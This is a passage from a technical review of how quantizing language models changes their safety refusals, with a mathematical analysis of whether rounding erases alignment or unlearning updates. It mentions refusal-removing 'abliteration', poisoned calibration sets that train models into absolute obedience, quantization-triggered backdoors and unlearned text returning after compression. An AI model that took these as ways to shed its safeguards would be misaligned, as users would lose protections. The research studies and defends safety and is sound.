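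The model has to write free answers, because multiple-choice questions can miss a complete loss of refusals. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) included an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 16-bit copy edited to stop it refusing. This copy and the intact model both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. On difficult questions with free answers, a judge rated 93.1% of the intact model's answers safe, but only 63.3% of the edited copy's.

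A test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that quantization can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

One answer per request is rarely enough to test whether a model refuses, because language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution and may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an attack success rate of 0.3% for the 16-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat in their standard test, but between 18% and 30% for the same model when they varied the sampling settings. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, avoids the randomness but shows only one of the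 answers that users might receive.

The choice of judge can affect the measured refusal rate more than the choice of quantizer. The simplest judge searches for phrases such as "I cannot", while others use a second language model to read the whole answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, applied both kinds to a 4-bit Mistral 7B model, and the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, ran the 16-bit Qwen3-4B twice on SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe requests. The model complied with 14.7% of them according to one language-model judge and 35.9% according to another. They attribute the gap to the judges, although the first test also put five examples before each request, which may have changed the answers.

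A tester should therefore use one judge throughout and check some of its labels. Kharinaev and colleagues compared their judge, the language model Gemma 2 27B, with human raters and found 92% agreement. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. Most disagreements involved harmful content accompanied by disclaimers, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged more strictly.

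### Telling a broken model from an unsafe one

A judge may count nonsense as compliance because it is not a refusal. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) recorded attack success rates of 100% on two benchmarks after converting Gemma-7B-Instruct with SmoothQuant, a method that stores weights and activations in 8 bits. The converted model produced irrelevant or invalid text whatever the request, and they excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

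A partly damaged model is harder to recognize. In Agnihotri and colleagues' test of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 56.7% to 77.6%, but a separate check for repeated phrases marked 42% of the 4-bit answers as incoherent. The two shares add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of the answers were both "compliant" and incoherent, almost as large as the 20.9-point rise in compliance. The model's score on a programming test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, which confirms that the damage was general.

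A separate label for broken answers solves much of this problem. Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists label answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error, where "error" covered gibberish and repetition. For Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 2 bits with the QuIP# method, the safe share fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe answers accounted for 6.1 points of the fall and errors for 5.6. With only two labels, safe and not safe, the loss of safety would have looked almost twice as large.

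The tester should also run a general-ability benchmark at both precisions. For the most heavily compressed models, *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recommends a perplexity check or a test on 100 common words, because some 2-bit files in circulation are unusable and carry no warning. These checks can only supplement the safety test, because a model that passes them may still have lost its refusals.

The overall refusal rate can also stay the same while responses to individual requests change in both directions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 4-bit storage of the cache that a model builds up as it reads, with the weights unchanged. Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of AdvBench requests both before and after. The paper reports a flip rate of 10.6% from refusal to answer, so about as many requests must have changed from answer to refusal. Weight quantization could have the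 same effect, and comparing responses request by request would reveal it.

Finally, a developer can build a model that misbehaves only once it is quantized, so a pass at 16 bits is no guarantee.

### Results at 8 bits

Most 8-bit models refuse about as often as their 16-bit versions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in bf16 and 89.7% in FP8, and complied with 81.5% of harmless requests in bf16 and 81.6% in FP8. Al Hakim and colleagues tested FP8 and LLM.int8(), an 8-bit integer method, on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three random seeds, attack success rates on Do-Not-Answer changed by at most 2.3 points.

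Results are similar for integer formats and for file formats used on personal computers. Agnihotri and colleagues found that INT8 lowered compliance on SORRY-Bench by 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B and raised it by 3.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Kadadekar tested the 8-bit version of GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, on four models, and the refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points.

The exception is Chen and colleagues' test with varied sampling, in which the 8-bit AWQ version of Llama-2-7B-Chat had attack success rates 3 to 16 points above the 16-bit model's. At every setting, the 8-bit rate was within 3.3 points of the 4-bit rate. The rounding step at 8 bits is about a seventeenth of the step at 4 bits, so rounding error should have produced a much wider gap. Some other difference between the 16-bit and AWQ runs may have caused the increase, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

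### Results at 4 bits and below

At 4 bits, results range from no change to a near-total loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues applied four quantizers to two models and tested them on OpenSafetyMini, 1,067 questions chosen because a model would often decline them. Besides AWQ, they used QUIK, which rounds weights to evenly spaced values but leaves the most important weight vectors unquantized, and two vector quantizers, QuIP# and AQLM, which encode several weights together. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge rated safe.

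| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a quantizer's safety on one model is weak evidence of its safety on another. Bit width alone is also a poor predictor of safety. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits gave more safe answers than QuIP# at 4 bits.

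Refusal behavior changed little at 4 bits in several 2026 tests. Beam declined 88.5% of harmful requests in NVFP4, 0.4 percentage points less than in bf16, and complied with slightly more harmless ones. With GPTQ and AWQ, Al Hakim and colleagues found changes of at most 2.9 points on Do-Not-Answer and 2.3 points on HEx-PHI, both sets of harmful prompts.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests before quantization, 11.0% under AWQ and 19.0% under a simpler INT4 quantizer. Each test used 300 requests, so the rise under INT4 amounts to 13 more answers, which could be due to chance. On DeceptionBench, which measures willingness to help with deception, INT4 raised the rate from 42.7% to 53.7%. This increase is less likely to be due to chance, especially as the model still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before.

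Kadadekar reports by far the largest losses from quantization without further training. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, refusals fell by at least 10 points while general quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Refusals fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ for Llama 3.2 1B, by 23 and 21 for Llama 3.2 3B, and by 16 and 12 for Mistral 7B. Changes were somewhat smaller when scored by the language-model judge, at most 57 points under AWQ and 51 under GPTQ.

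Refusal rates changed much less in the same audit's GGUF models. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit variant, no judged refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, and the largest changes were 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. The audit does not explain why 4-bit GGUF and 4-bit AWQ differ so much. Kadadekar's measure of quality, BERTScore, rose by more than 8 points when AWQ or GPTQ compressed Llama 3.2 1B. Rounding would not normally improve a model, so a difference in software or prompt format may have contributed to both the higher score and the loss of refusals.

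### Calibration sets in Q-resafe

Quantizers that train the model on a calibration set can weaken refusals through that training as well as the rounding. Chen and colleagues, who also propose a repair method, tested three such quantizers on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AQLM fine-tunes the model after compression, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating rounding, and QLoRA trains small adapters on top of a quantized model.

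The experiment used three calibration sets. The directly harmful set contained ten AdvBench instructions with harmful answers. The indirectly harmful set contained ten non-toxic examples that trained the model to take on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. The benign set came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was 0.3% before quantization.

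| Version | Benign set | Indirectly harmful set | Directly harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, trained on the set | not given | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| AQLM, 8 bits | 17.1 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| AQLM, 4 bits | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 8 bits | 15.1 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 4 bits | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA, 8 bits | 41.7 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| QLoRA, 4 bits | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The first row, from the paper's appendix, gives the rates without quantization. Training on ten harmful examples raised the rate to 50.0%, and training on the obedience examples raised it to 68.2%, so most of the damage in the two harmful columns comes from the training data. With 100 directly harmful examples, the 16-bit model reached 80.3% and the 4-bit AQLM model 81.9%, so compression made almost no further difference.

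Quantization may still make such training more damaging. In the harmful columns, every quantized model has a higher rate than the 16-bit model, and *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports more generally that quantized models lose their safety alignment more easily during fine-tuning.

The benign column is the hardest to interpret because it lacks a 16-bit comparison. Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization weakens safety even with harmless calibration data. However, each method's 4-bit and 8-bit rates differ by less than 2 points, although the rounding step is much larger at 4 bits. Training on ordinary conversations is a more likely cause of the weakened safety than rounding. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work in which benign fine-tuning weakened the safety of unquantized models.

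With AWQ, which involves no such training, the attack success rate in the test with varied sampling rose 17.3 points, from 25.1% at 16 bits to 42.4% at 4 bits. The 42.4% is the paper's headline figure, but comparing it with the starting rate of 0.3% would greatly exaggerate the effect, because that rate comes from a different sampling setting. Across all six settings, the increase ranged from 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and from 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma.

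Attack success rates climb faster below 4 bits. In a separate comparison of Llama-2-7B-Chat at several bit widths, the rate with AWQ was 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. Chen and colleagues also tested the 4-bit formats of the bitsandbytes library and found rates of 23.9% for NF4 and 35.2% for FP4.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of safety. For Mistral 7B under 4-bit AWQ, Kharinaev and colleagues found 1.7 points fewer safe answers, while Kadadekar found 15.9 points fewer refusals. Both results can be right, because an answer that explains why a plan is dangerous may be safe without being a refusal. Kadadekar's keyword search and language-model judge also gave results 65 points apart on the Mistral family.

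The subject of the requests may also matter. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) reports that 4-bit GPTQ cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on 450 harmful medical requests by 17.8%, while the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 1.2%. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied 4-bit GPTQ to the same model, its attack success rate on general requests rose by only 0.2 points on Do-Not-Answer and 2.3 on HEx-PHI. The results differ partly because the 17.8% is relative to the starting rate. No model in the medical study refused more than 74.9% of requests at 16 bits, so the fall was at most 13 points. Twagirayezu and Mitra also used a keyword classifier and greedy decoding, whereas Al Hakim and colleagues used trained classifiers.

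Quantization can also reduce safety more in some languages than in others. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, GPTQ left Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe answers almost unchanged in English (87.1% to 87.0%) but cut it from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic and from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean. The judge could also label answers as invalid, so some of the lost safe answers may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice. This is a particular concern for Llama-3.1-8B, whose share of safe answers in Arabic fell from 31.9% to 15.3% under GPTQ. Its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions also fell, from 76.5% to 34.7%, which suggests general damage to the model.

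Smaller models seem to be more fragile. In Kadadekar's audit, the losses under AWQ and GPTQ shrank steadily from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 broke down at a bit width the 4-billion-parameter version tolerated. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, but both suggest that results from 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for the smaller models people run on phones and laptops.

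The calibration text used for GPTQ may also affect whether refusals survive quantization, but there is little direct evidence. Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced general text from Wikipedia with clinical text and found that scores recovered on one set of medical exam questions but fell further on another. The choice of text can therefore change which abilities survive.

Studies from 2024 already disagreed in similar ways. Al Hakim and colleagues report that one found moderate quantization could improve resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards while heavier quantization reduced it, and another found that 4-bit Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness.

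### The missing control

None of these studies reports refusal rates for the quantized original model, so none can show that rounding undid a safety update. Suppose an aligned model refuses 90% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 60% at 4 bits, while the original refuses 10% at 16 bits. The aligned model's drop alone doesn't show whether the update was erased. If the original still refuses 10% at 4 bits, the safety training accounts for 50 percentage points of refusals, so rounding has not completely erased it. If the original also refuses 60% at 4 bits, the result is consistent with complete erasure.

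Some studies do include controls, but for other purposes. Chen and colleagues trained a 16-bit model on harmful data to separate the effect of that data from the effect of quantization. Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama indicates how low the safe share falls when refusals are deliberately removed. That editing lowered the safe share by 29.8 points, while the worst 4-bit result for Llama, under QuIP#, was a loss of 8.6 points, less than a third as much. Rounding therefore looks unlikely to have erased the whole update in cases like this, but it could still have removed part of it.

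Twagirayezu and Mitra unintentionally show why the control matters. One of their models, Meditron-7B, is a Llama 2 base model further pretrained on medical text, and it cannot follow instructions reliably. Their keyword classifier still counted 10.2% of its answers as refusals at 16 bits and 7.3% at 4 bits. They report this as a 28.3% loss, the largest refusal loss in their abstract, but it is about 13 answers out of 450. Meditron-7B had no refusal training for rounding to erase, so the change must have another source.

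The right control is the checkpoint saved immediately before safety training. A publicly released base model is usually a poor substitute because it also lacks the instruction training that teaches a model to answer requests. Outside testers often have access only to the base model and the finished chat model, so usually only the developer can run this control.

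## Comparing the update with the rounding step

A developer who has kept the model from just before alignment training can compare its stored weights directly with those of the trained model. Both models are quantized with the same quantizer and settings, and the codes are converted back to ordinary numbers. This comparison needs no prompts or judges, but the developer can't use it to predict how the model will behave. Below, "old" and "new" are the unquantized models before and after alignment training, and Q(old) and Q(new) are their quantized versions. The update ΔW is new − old, and δ is the update to a single weight.

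### What to measure

Five measurements cover most of what a developer needs:

- the size of the update per weight, usually the root mean square of δ over all weights. Some papers instead give the relative displacement, which is the length of the whole update divided by the length of the whole set of weights. In the running example this is 0.0001 / 0.02, or 0.5%.
- the share of weights that moved, meaning that their 16-bit values differ between old and new.
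- the update divided by the rounding step, |δ| / step. Each group has its own step, so this ratio varies across the model.
- the share of stored codes that differ between Q(old) and Q(new).
- the projection ratio, ρ, which measures how much of the update remains in the difference between the two quantized models:

ρ = Σ δ × (Q(new) − Q(old)) / Σ δ²,

where both sums run over all the weights. If ρ is 1, the quantized models differ by the full update, measured along the update's own direction. If ρ is 0, nothing remains in that direction. Rounding can add large changes in other directions without affecting ρ.

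The share of weights that changed depends on the counting rule. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance can misjudge which weights changed. They count a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than that, so only weights with identical values count as unchanged. The share also depends on the precision of the saved files. In one set of unlearning runs by Yuan and Yuan, every weight had changed after ten epochs when they compared 32-bit values, but only 87.5% still differed after conversion to bf16.

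Rounding erases an update only if the codes and each group's rounding step both stay the same. The step depends on the largest weight in the group, so if training changes that weight, every non-zero code in the group represents a slightly different value. For example, raising the largest weight from 0.06 to 0.0601 changes the value of code 3 from 0.024 to 0.02404.

### Two differences that look alike

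The projection ratio uses Q(new) − Q(old), the difference between two quantized models. Some studies instead use Q(new) − old, which compares the quantized new model with the unquantized original. In the running example, the 4-bit quantizer stores the weight 0.0031 as 0 both before and after an update of 0.0001. Q(new) − Q(old) is 0, correctly indicating that the update was lost. Q(new) − old is −0.0031, which is 31 times the size of the update and has the opposite sign, because it includes the error from rounding the original weight.

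In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on conversations in a distinctive style and converted the result to FP8. They calculated the cosine similarity between Q(new) − old and ΔW. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. With one scale per block, the similarity was 0.24 and the signs matched for 54.5% of the weights. With one scale per channel, the figures were 0.26 and 62.5%.

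A low cosine mainly shows that the rounding errors are larger than the update, so these figures do not show that FP8 destroyed most of it. Subtracting ΔW from Q(new) − old leaves Q(new) − new, which is the ordinary rounding error of the new model. Masud and Shefa found that more than 99% of their panda update survived at 4 bits, but they measured ρ, which uses Q(new) − Q(old).

The cosine was also a poor guide to behaviour in Yu and colleagues' own tests. The model's style score, which ranges from 0 to 2, fell from 1.71 before quantization to 1.08 after block-wise FP8 conversion, with a cosine of 0.239. When they searched for quantization scales that minimized the rounding error, one setting gave almost the same cosine, 0.235, but a style score of only 0.26, close to the untrained model's 0.22.

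### How large alignment updates are

Unlearning updates are close in size to the 0.0001 in the running example. In Yuan and Yuan's early-stopped runs on Llama-2-7B, the root-mean-square update was between 0.00009 and 0.00016, depending on how the trainer stored the weights. Mishra and Mehreen applied gradient ascent with retain training to a Llama-2-7B model and found a mean change of 0.00003 and a maximum of 0.0165. But 83% of the weights did not change, so the mean among the rest was about 0.00017. An average over all the weights can therefore understate the changes that rounding acts on.

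Masud and Shefa report a total length of about 5.7 for the panda update. The layers they trained have roughly 6.5 billion weights, so the root-mean-square change is 0.00007 per weight.

Preference training and reinforcement learning tend to make smaller updates than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured relative displacement in open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. DPO stages moved the weights by 0.01% to 0.1% of their total length, and reinforcement learning moved them by similar amounts. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15%.

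The table shows some of these results as a typical change per weight and compares each change with the 4-bit step of 0.008. The last three rows assume a typical weight magnitude of 0.02, as in the running example.

| Training | Typical update per weight | Share of the 4-bit step |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, weights kept in 32 bits (Yuan and Yuan) | 0.00011 | 1.4% |
| Unlearning, weights kept in bf16 (Yuan and Yuan) | 0.00009 | 1.1% |
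| Panda preference (Masud and Shefa) | 0.00007 | 0.9% |
| DPO, OLMo-2-1B (Shiromani) | 0.000017 | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo-2-1B (Shiromani) | 0.000011 | 0.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B (Shiromani) | 0.003 | about 40% |

Updates from safety training can therefore fall at either end of this range. A DPO stage may move each weight several times less than unlearning does, while a long fine-tuning stage may move it thirty times more. Shiromani measured fine-tuning stages that taught general instruction-following and reasoning, so a short run on refusals alone would probably make a smaller update.

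The ratio of an update's size to the rounding step helps in judging whether rounding could erase the update, but it does not measure how much the update matters. A small update can still have a large effect. Shiromani compared each update with random weight changes of the same size, and the DPO updates shifted the model's predicted word probabilities between about 400 and 23,000 times as much as the random changes did.

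Many weights also look unchanged in released files. Zhu and colleagues compared 12 models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code, with their starting checkpoints. Between 36% and 92% of the bf16 weights were identical, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Most of the unchanged weights changed when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so the earlier updates had been too small for bf16 to store. Shiromani found the same effect after a DPO run that kept its weights in 32 bits. Rounding the final model to bf16 left 48% of its weights identical to the starting checkpoint.

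Results for a single training step look far more extreme. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one reinforcement-learning run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, more than 99% of the 32-bit weights changed at each step, but only 0.6% of their bf16 copies did. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that 1.27% of the one-step changes in an 8-billion-parameter model were still visible in bf16. These figures are a poor guide to the whole update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a trainer that keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights accumulates the small changes there until they are large enough to alter the bf16 value.

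### The same-interval argument

The usual explanation for why unlearned text returns after quantization is that the update is far smaller than the rounding step, so most weights stay in the same interval and keep their codes. The quantized unlearned model is then nearly identical to the quantized original and, like it, can still reproduce the text.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. Their formula gives a 4-bit step of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56. They conclude that a change must exceed 12.5 to appear in the 4-bit model, but only 0.78 to appear in the 8-bit model. By this reasoning, unlearning survived at 8 bits in their tests because the step was smaller.

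Mishra and Mehreen tested the argument by counting the weights that had the same code in the unlearned and original models. With one scale for the whole model, 87.2% of weights matched at 16 bits, 99.2% at 8 bits and 100.0% at 4 bits. With a separate scale for each weight matrix, 99.94% matched at 4 bits. They concluded that the quantized unlearned model was functionally indistinguishable from the original.

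These counts come from an unusually coarse quantizer. With a single scale for the whole model, the 4-bit step was 0.268, more than thirty times the step in the running example. Nearly all weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 would fall into one or two intervals of that width, so a language model quantized this way would hardly work. For their behavioural tests of plain rounding, Mishra and Mehreen used the bitsandbytes library, which gives each small group of weights its own scale. The 100% overlap therefore comes from a different quantizer than the one that restored the text.

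The argument also leaves out where each weight starts within its rounding interval. A threshold of half a step, such as Zhang and colleagues' 12.5, applies only to a weight at the centre of its interval, a condition that Miahi and Belilovsky state for bf16. The weight 0.01195 in the running example started just below a boundary, so an update of 0.0001 was enough to change its 4-bit code.

An update at least as large as the step always changes the code. A smaller update changes it only if the weight starts close enough to a rounding boundary for the update to carry it across. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) write in *Forgetting Only What Matters* that if a large fraction of the changed weights keep their codes, the quantized unlearned model can move closer to the quantized original. Abitante and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two models become the same once most weights keep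 their codes.

Even if most weights keep their codes, each of the others moves by a whole step, which is eighty times the update in the running example. A few large changes could therefore make up for the many small ones that rounding removes.

### What rounding does on average

Under simple assumptions, the weights that change after rounding make up exactly, on average, for those that don't. Yuan and Yuan state this as a lemma and credit it to work on dither by Schuchman (1964) and by Gray and Stockham (1993). Dither is random noise that engineers add to a signal before rounding it so that the rounding errors average out. In a neural network, the weights are scattered within their rounding intervals, which can have the same effect without any added noise.

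Suppose a quantizer's values are evenly spaced and the update δ is smaller in magnitude than the step between them. Suppose also that a weight is equally likely to start anywhere in its rounding interval, whatever the size and sign of δ. The change in the stored value then has mean δ and variance step × |δ| − δ².

To prove this, take a positive update and consider the distance from the old weight up to the next boundary. This distance is equally likely to have any value between 0 and one step. The new weight crosses the boundary if the distance is no greater than δ, which has a probability of δ / step. If it crosses, the stored value rises by one step, and otherwise it stays the same. The mean change is therefore

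(δ / step) × step = δ.

The mean of the squared change is

(δ / step) × step² = step × δ,

and subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of step × δ − δ². For a negative update, the same reasoning applies to the boundary below, with the signs reversed.

The table applies the lemma to an update of 0.0001. Its last two rows give the cosines that result from the two ways of measuring the difference.

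| | INT4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.008 | 0.00047 |
| Share of weights whose code changes | 1.25% | about 21% |
| Size of the change when the code changes | 0.008 | 0.00047 |
| Mean change over all weights | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.00089 | 0.00019 |
| Cosine of Q(new) − Q(old) with ΔW | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Cosine of Q(new) − old with ΔW | 0.04 | 0.59 |

In a row of 4,096 weights, about 51 codes change at 4 bits, each by 0.008, for a total of 0.41. At 8 bits, about 870 codes change, each by 0.00047, for the same total. The 4,096 original updates of 0.0001 also add up to 0.41. The expected value of ρ is therefore 1 at both widths, even though 98.75% of the 4-bit codes are unchanged. A high share of unchanged codes is not enough to show that rounding erased an update.

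The lemma also undermines the explanation that unlearning survives at 8 bits because the rounding step is finer. On average, 8-bit rounding preserves no more of the update than 4-bit rounding does, although the amount preserved varies less. If unlearned text returns at 4 bits but not at 8, the cause must be the greater variation at 4 bits, the larger rounding errors elsewhere in the model, or a failure of the lemma's assumptions.

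The cosines are low because rounding adds changes that do not point in the direction of the update. The cosine is √(δ / step) for Q(new) − Q(old) and δ / √(δ² + step² / 12) for Q(new) − old, where step² / 12 is the variance of an error spread evenly over one step. So at 4 bits, an update that survives rounding in full can have a cosine of only 0.04. Yu and colleagues' values of 0.24 and 0.26 could come from an update that survived or from one that was partly lost.

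### How evenly the weights must be spread

The lemma holds if the weights spread smoothly over several intervals, so that their positions within the intervals are close to uniform. The weights themselves need not follow a uniform distribution. Yuan and Yuan make this precise with an approximation. If the updates are unrelated to the weights' positions, ρ is roughly the sum, over all boundaries between codes, of the gap between the two neighbouring stored values times the density of weights at that boundary. This sum uses rectangles to approximate the area under the density curve, which is 1.

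For normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a rounding step of 0.008, summing over the 14 boundaries between codes −7 and 7 gives 0.995. The sum is slightly below 1 because the largest weights have no further boundary to cross.

Mishra and Mehreen's 4-bit step of 0.268 is so wide that the approximation's result depends heavily on where the grid falls. If zero lies in the middle of an interval, almost no weights are near a boundary, and ρ is close to 0. If zero lies on a boundary, ρ is above 5, so rounding would make the update more than five times larger.

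Compared with their code counts, the lemma predicts too few changes at 8 bits and too many at 4 bits. At 8 bits, dividing the mean change by the step predicts that 0.18% of codes will change, but 0.81% did. At 4 bits the prediction is 0.011%, but the reported overlap of 100.00% implies that less than 0.005% changed. The lemma therefore gives a baseline, but the changes still have to be measured in the stored weights.

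### Signal and noise

Even if the average change equals the update, the scatter around that average could hide the update, depending on how many weights contribute.

Suppose that d weights each receive an update of size δ, and add up the changes in their stored values, counting a change as positive when it has the same sign as the update. The expected total is d × δ. If the weights' positions are independent of one another, their variances add up as well, to slightly less than d × step × δ. Dividing the expected total by its standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about

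d × δ / √(d × step × δ) = √(d × δ / step).

The quantity under the last square root is the expected number of codes that change. At 4 bits, about 51 codes change in a row of 4,096 weights, so the ratio is √51, or about 7. In a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 210,000 codes change and the ratio is 458. At 8 bits, the ratios are about 30 for the row and 1,900 for the matrix.

The expected scatter in ρ is the inverse of the ratio. At 4 bits, ρ should be within about 14% of 1 for a typical row and within about 0.2% for a typical matrix. A developer who measures ρ = 0.9 for a whole matrix can therefore rule out chance and look for a failed assumption.

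The ratio is lower when fewer weights move. If only 17% of the weights in the row had moved, as in Mishra and Mehreen's model, and each by 0.0001, the ratio for the row would fall from 7 to 3. The ratio for the matrix would still be almost 190.

These ratios apply only along the update's own direction. For any other direction, Yuan and Yuan give a lower bound on the ratio:

|Σ g × δ| / √(step × Σ g² × |δ|),

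where g is the number that multiplies each weight's change. If every g is +1 or −1 at random, the contributions of the update mostly cancel, and the ratio falls to about √(δ / step). That is 0.11 at 4 bits, however many weights there are.

In a real layer, the inputs correspond to g, because the layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. The update has a clear effect on the layer's output only when the inputs line up with it. Training builds the update from the inputs that the training text produces, so inputs from similar text are likely to line up with it somewhat, but there is less reason to expect this from unrelated text.

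### What the calculation assumes

Yuan and Yuan call the uniform positions a heuristic assumption, meaning that it helps to explain why updates often survive but does not follow from the size of the network or the design of the quantizer. The complete calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each weight's position within its interval is uniform and unrelated to its update. Training in bf16 can break this by confining the changes to weights near zero, and a model converted from FP8 can start with its weights already on the FP8 grid.
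- The positions of different weights are independent. The variance and the signal-to-noise ratio need this, but the mean does not.
- The stored values are evenly spaced, and no weight lies beyond the last of them. NF4 and FP4 have uneven spacing, so for them the approximation based on boundaries is more suitable.
- Both models use the same scales. Yuan and Yuan handle changes of scale by splitting ρ into one part from boundary crossings and another from the shift in scale.
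- The quantizer rounds each weight separately, which GPTQ does not.
- Many weights share the update, and their contributions are of similar size.

The noise in the ratio also excludes most of the rounding error. At 4 bits, each weight's rounding error has a root mean square of step / √12, or 0.0023, which is 23 times the update. Most weights keep their code, so the two quantized models have nearly the same errors, which largely cancel in Q(new) − Q(old). Under the lemma's assumptions, the two models' errors in the running example would have a cosine similarity of 0.93. For the panda update, Masud and Shefa measured 0.96 with NF4 and 0.88 with HQQ, another 4-bit quantizer that needs no calibration text.

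Users run only the new model, where nothing cancels this error. Against the full rounding error, the 4-bit signal-to-noise ratio falls from 7 to 2.8 for the row and from 458 to 177 for the matrix. The update is still easy to detect along its own direction in the matrix, but the rounding error also shifts the weights in every other direction, and the trained behaviour depends on those directions too.

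## When rounding erases an update

By the dither lemma, a small update survives rounding on average because some weights start close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. Rounding erases the update when none of the weights that training moves cross a boundary. This can happen if the trainer moves only weights inside the zero cell (the interval that rounds to zero), or if the original model's weights sit in the middle of their rounding intervals before training starts.

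### How bf16 storage freezes weights

At every step, the optimizer adds a small change to each weight and stores the sum (the write-back). If the trainer stores weights in bf16, it rounds the sum to the nearest bf16 value, and a change smaller than half the gap to the next value disappears. The next step starts from the same stored weight, so the lost changes do not accumulate.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is typical for unlearning, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 or less. The table compares that change with the gaps between bf16 values.

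| Weight magnitude | Gap between bf16 values | Smallest step that can change the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 to 0.0039 | 0.000015 | 0.000008 |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 0.000031 | 0.000015 |
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 |
| 0.0156 to 0.0313 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 |

A step of 0.00001 can change the weights in the first row, which are below 2⁻⁸ (0.0039), but not those in the other rows. A weight of 0.02 would need a step six times larger. After 58 steps of 0.00001 in the same direction, a 32-bit copy of that weight would have moved by 0.00058, while the bf16 weight would not have changed.

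Yuan and Yuan turn this into a general rule. If no step is larger than B, no weight above 2ᵏ ever moves, where

k = ⌊log₂(256 × B)⌋ + 1

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With B = 0.00001, k is −8. Weights that start between −2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁸ can move, but they cannot leave that range. Adam sometimes takes steps slightly larger than the learning rate. The largest that Yuan and Yuan sampled on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 1.29 times the rate, which gives the same k. Halving the learning rate lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁹, and doubling it raises the threshold to 2⁻⁷.

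A trainer that keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights avoids the problem, because the small steps add up in that copy.

### From frozen weights to an erased update

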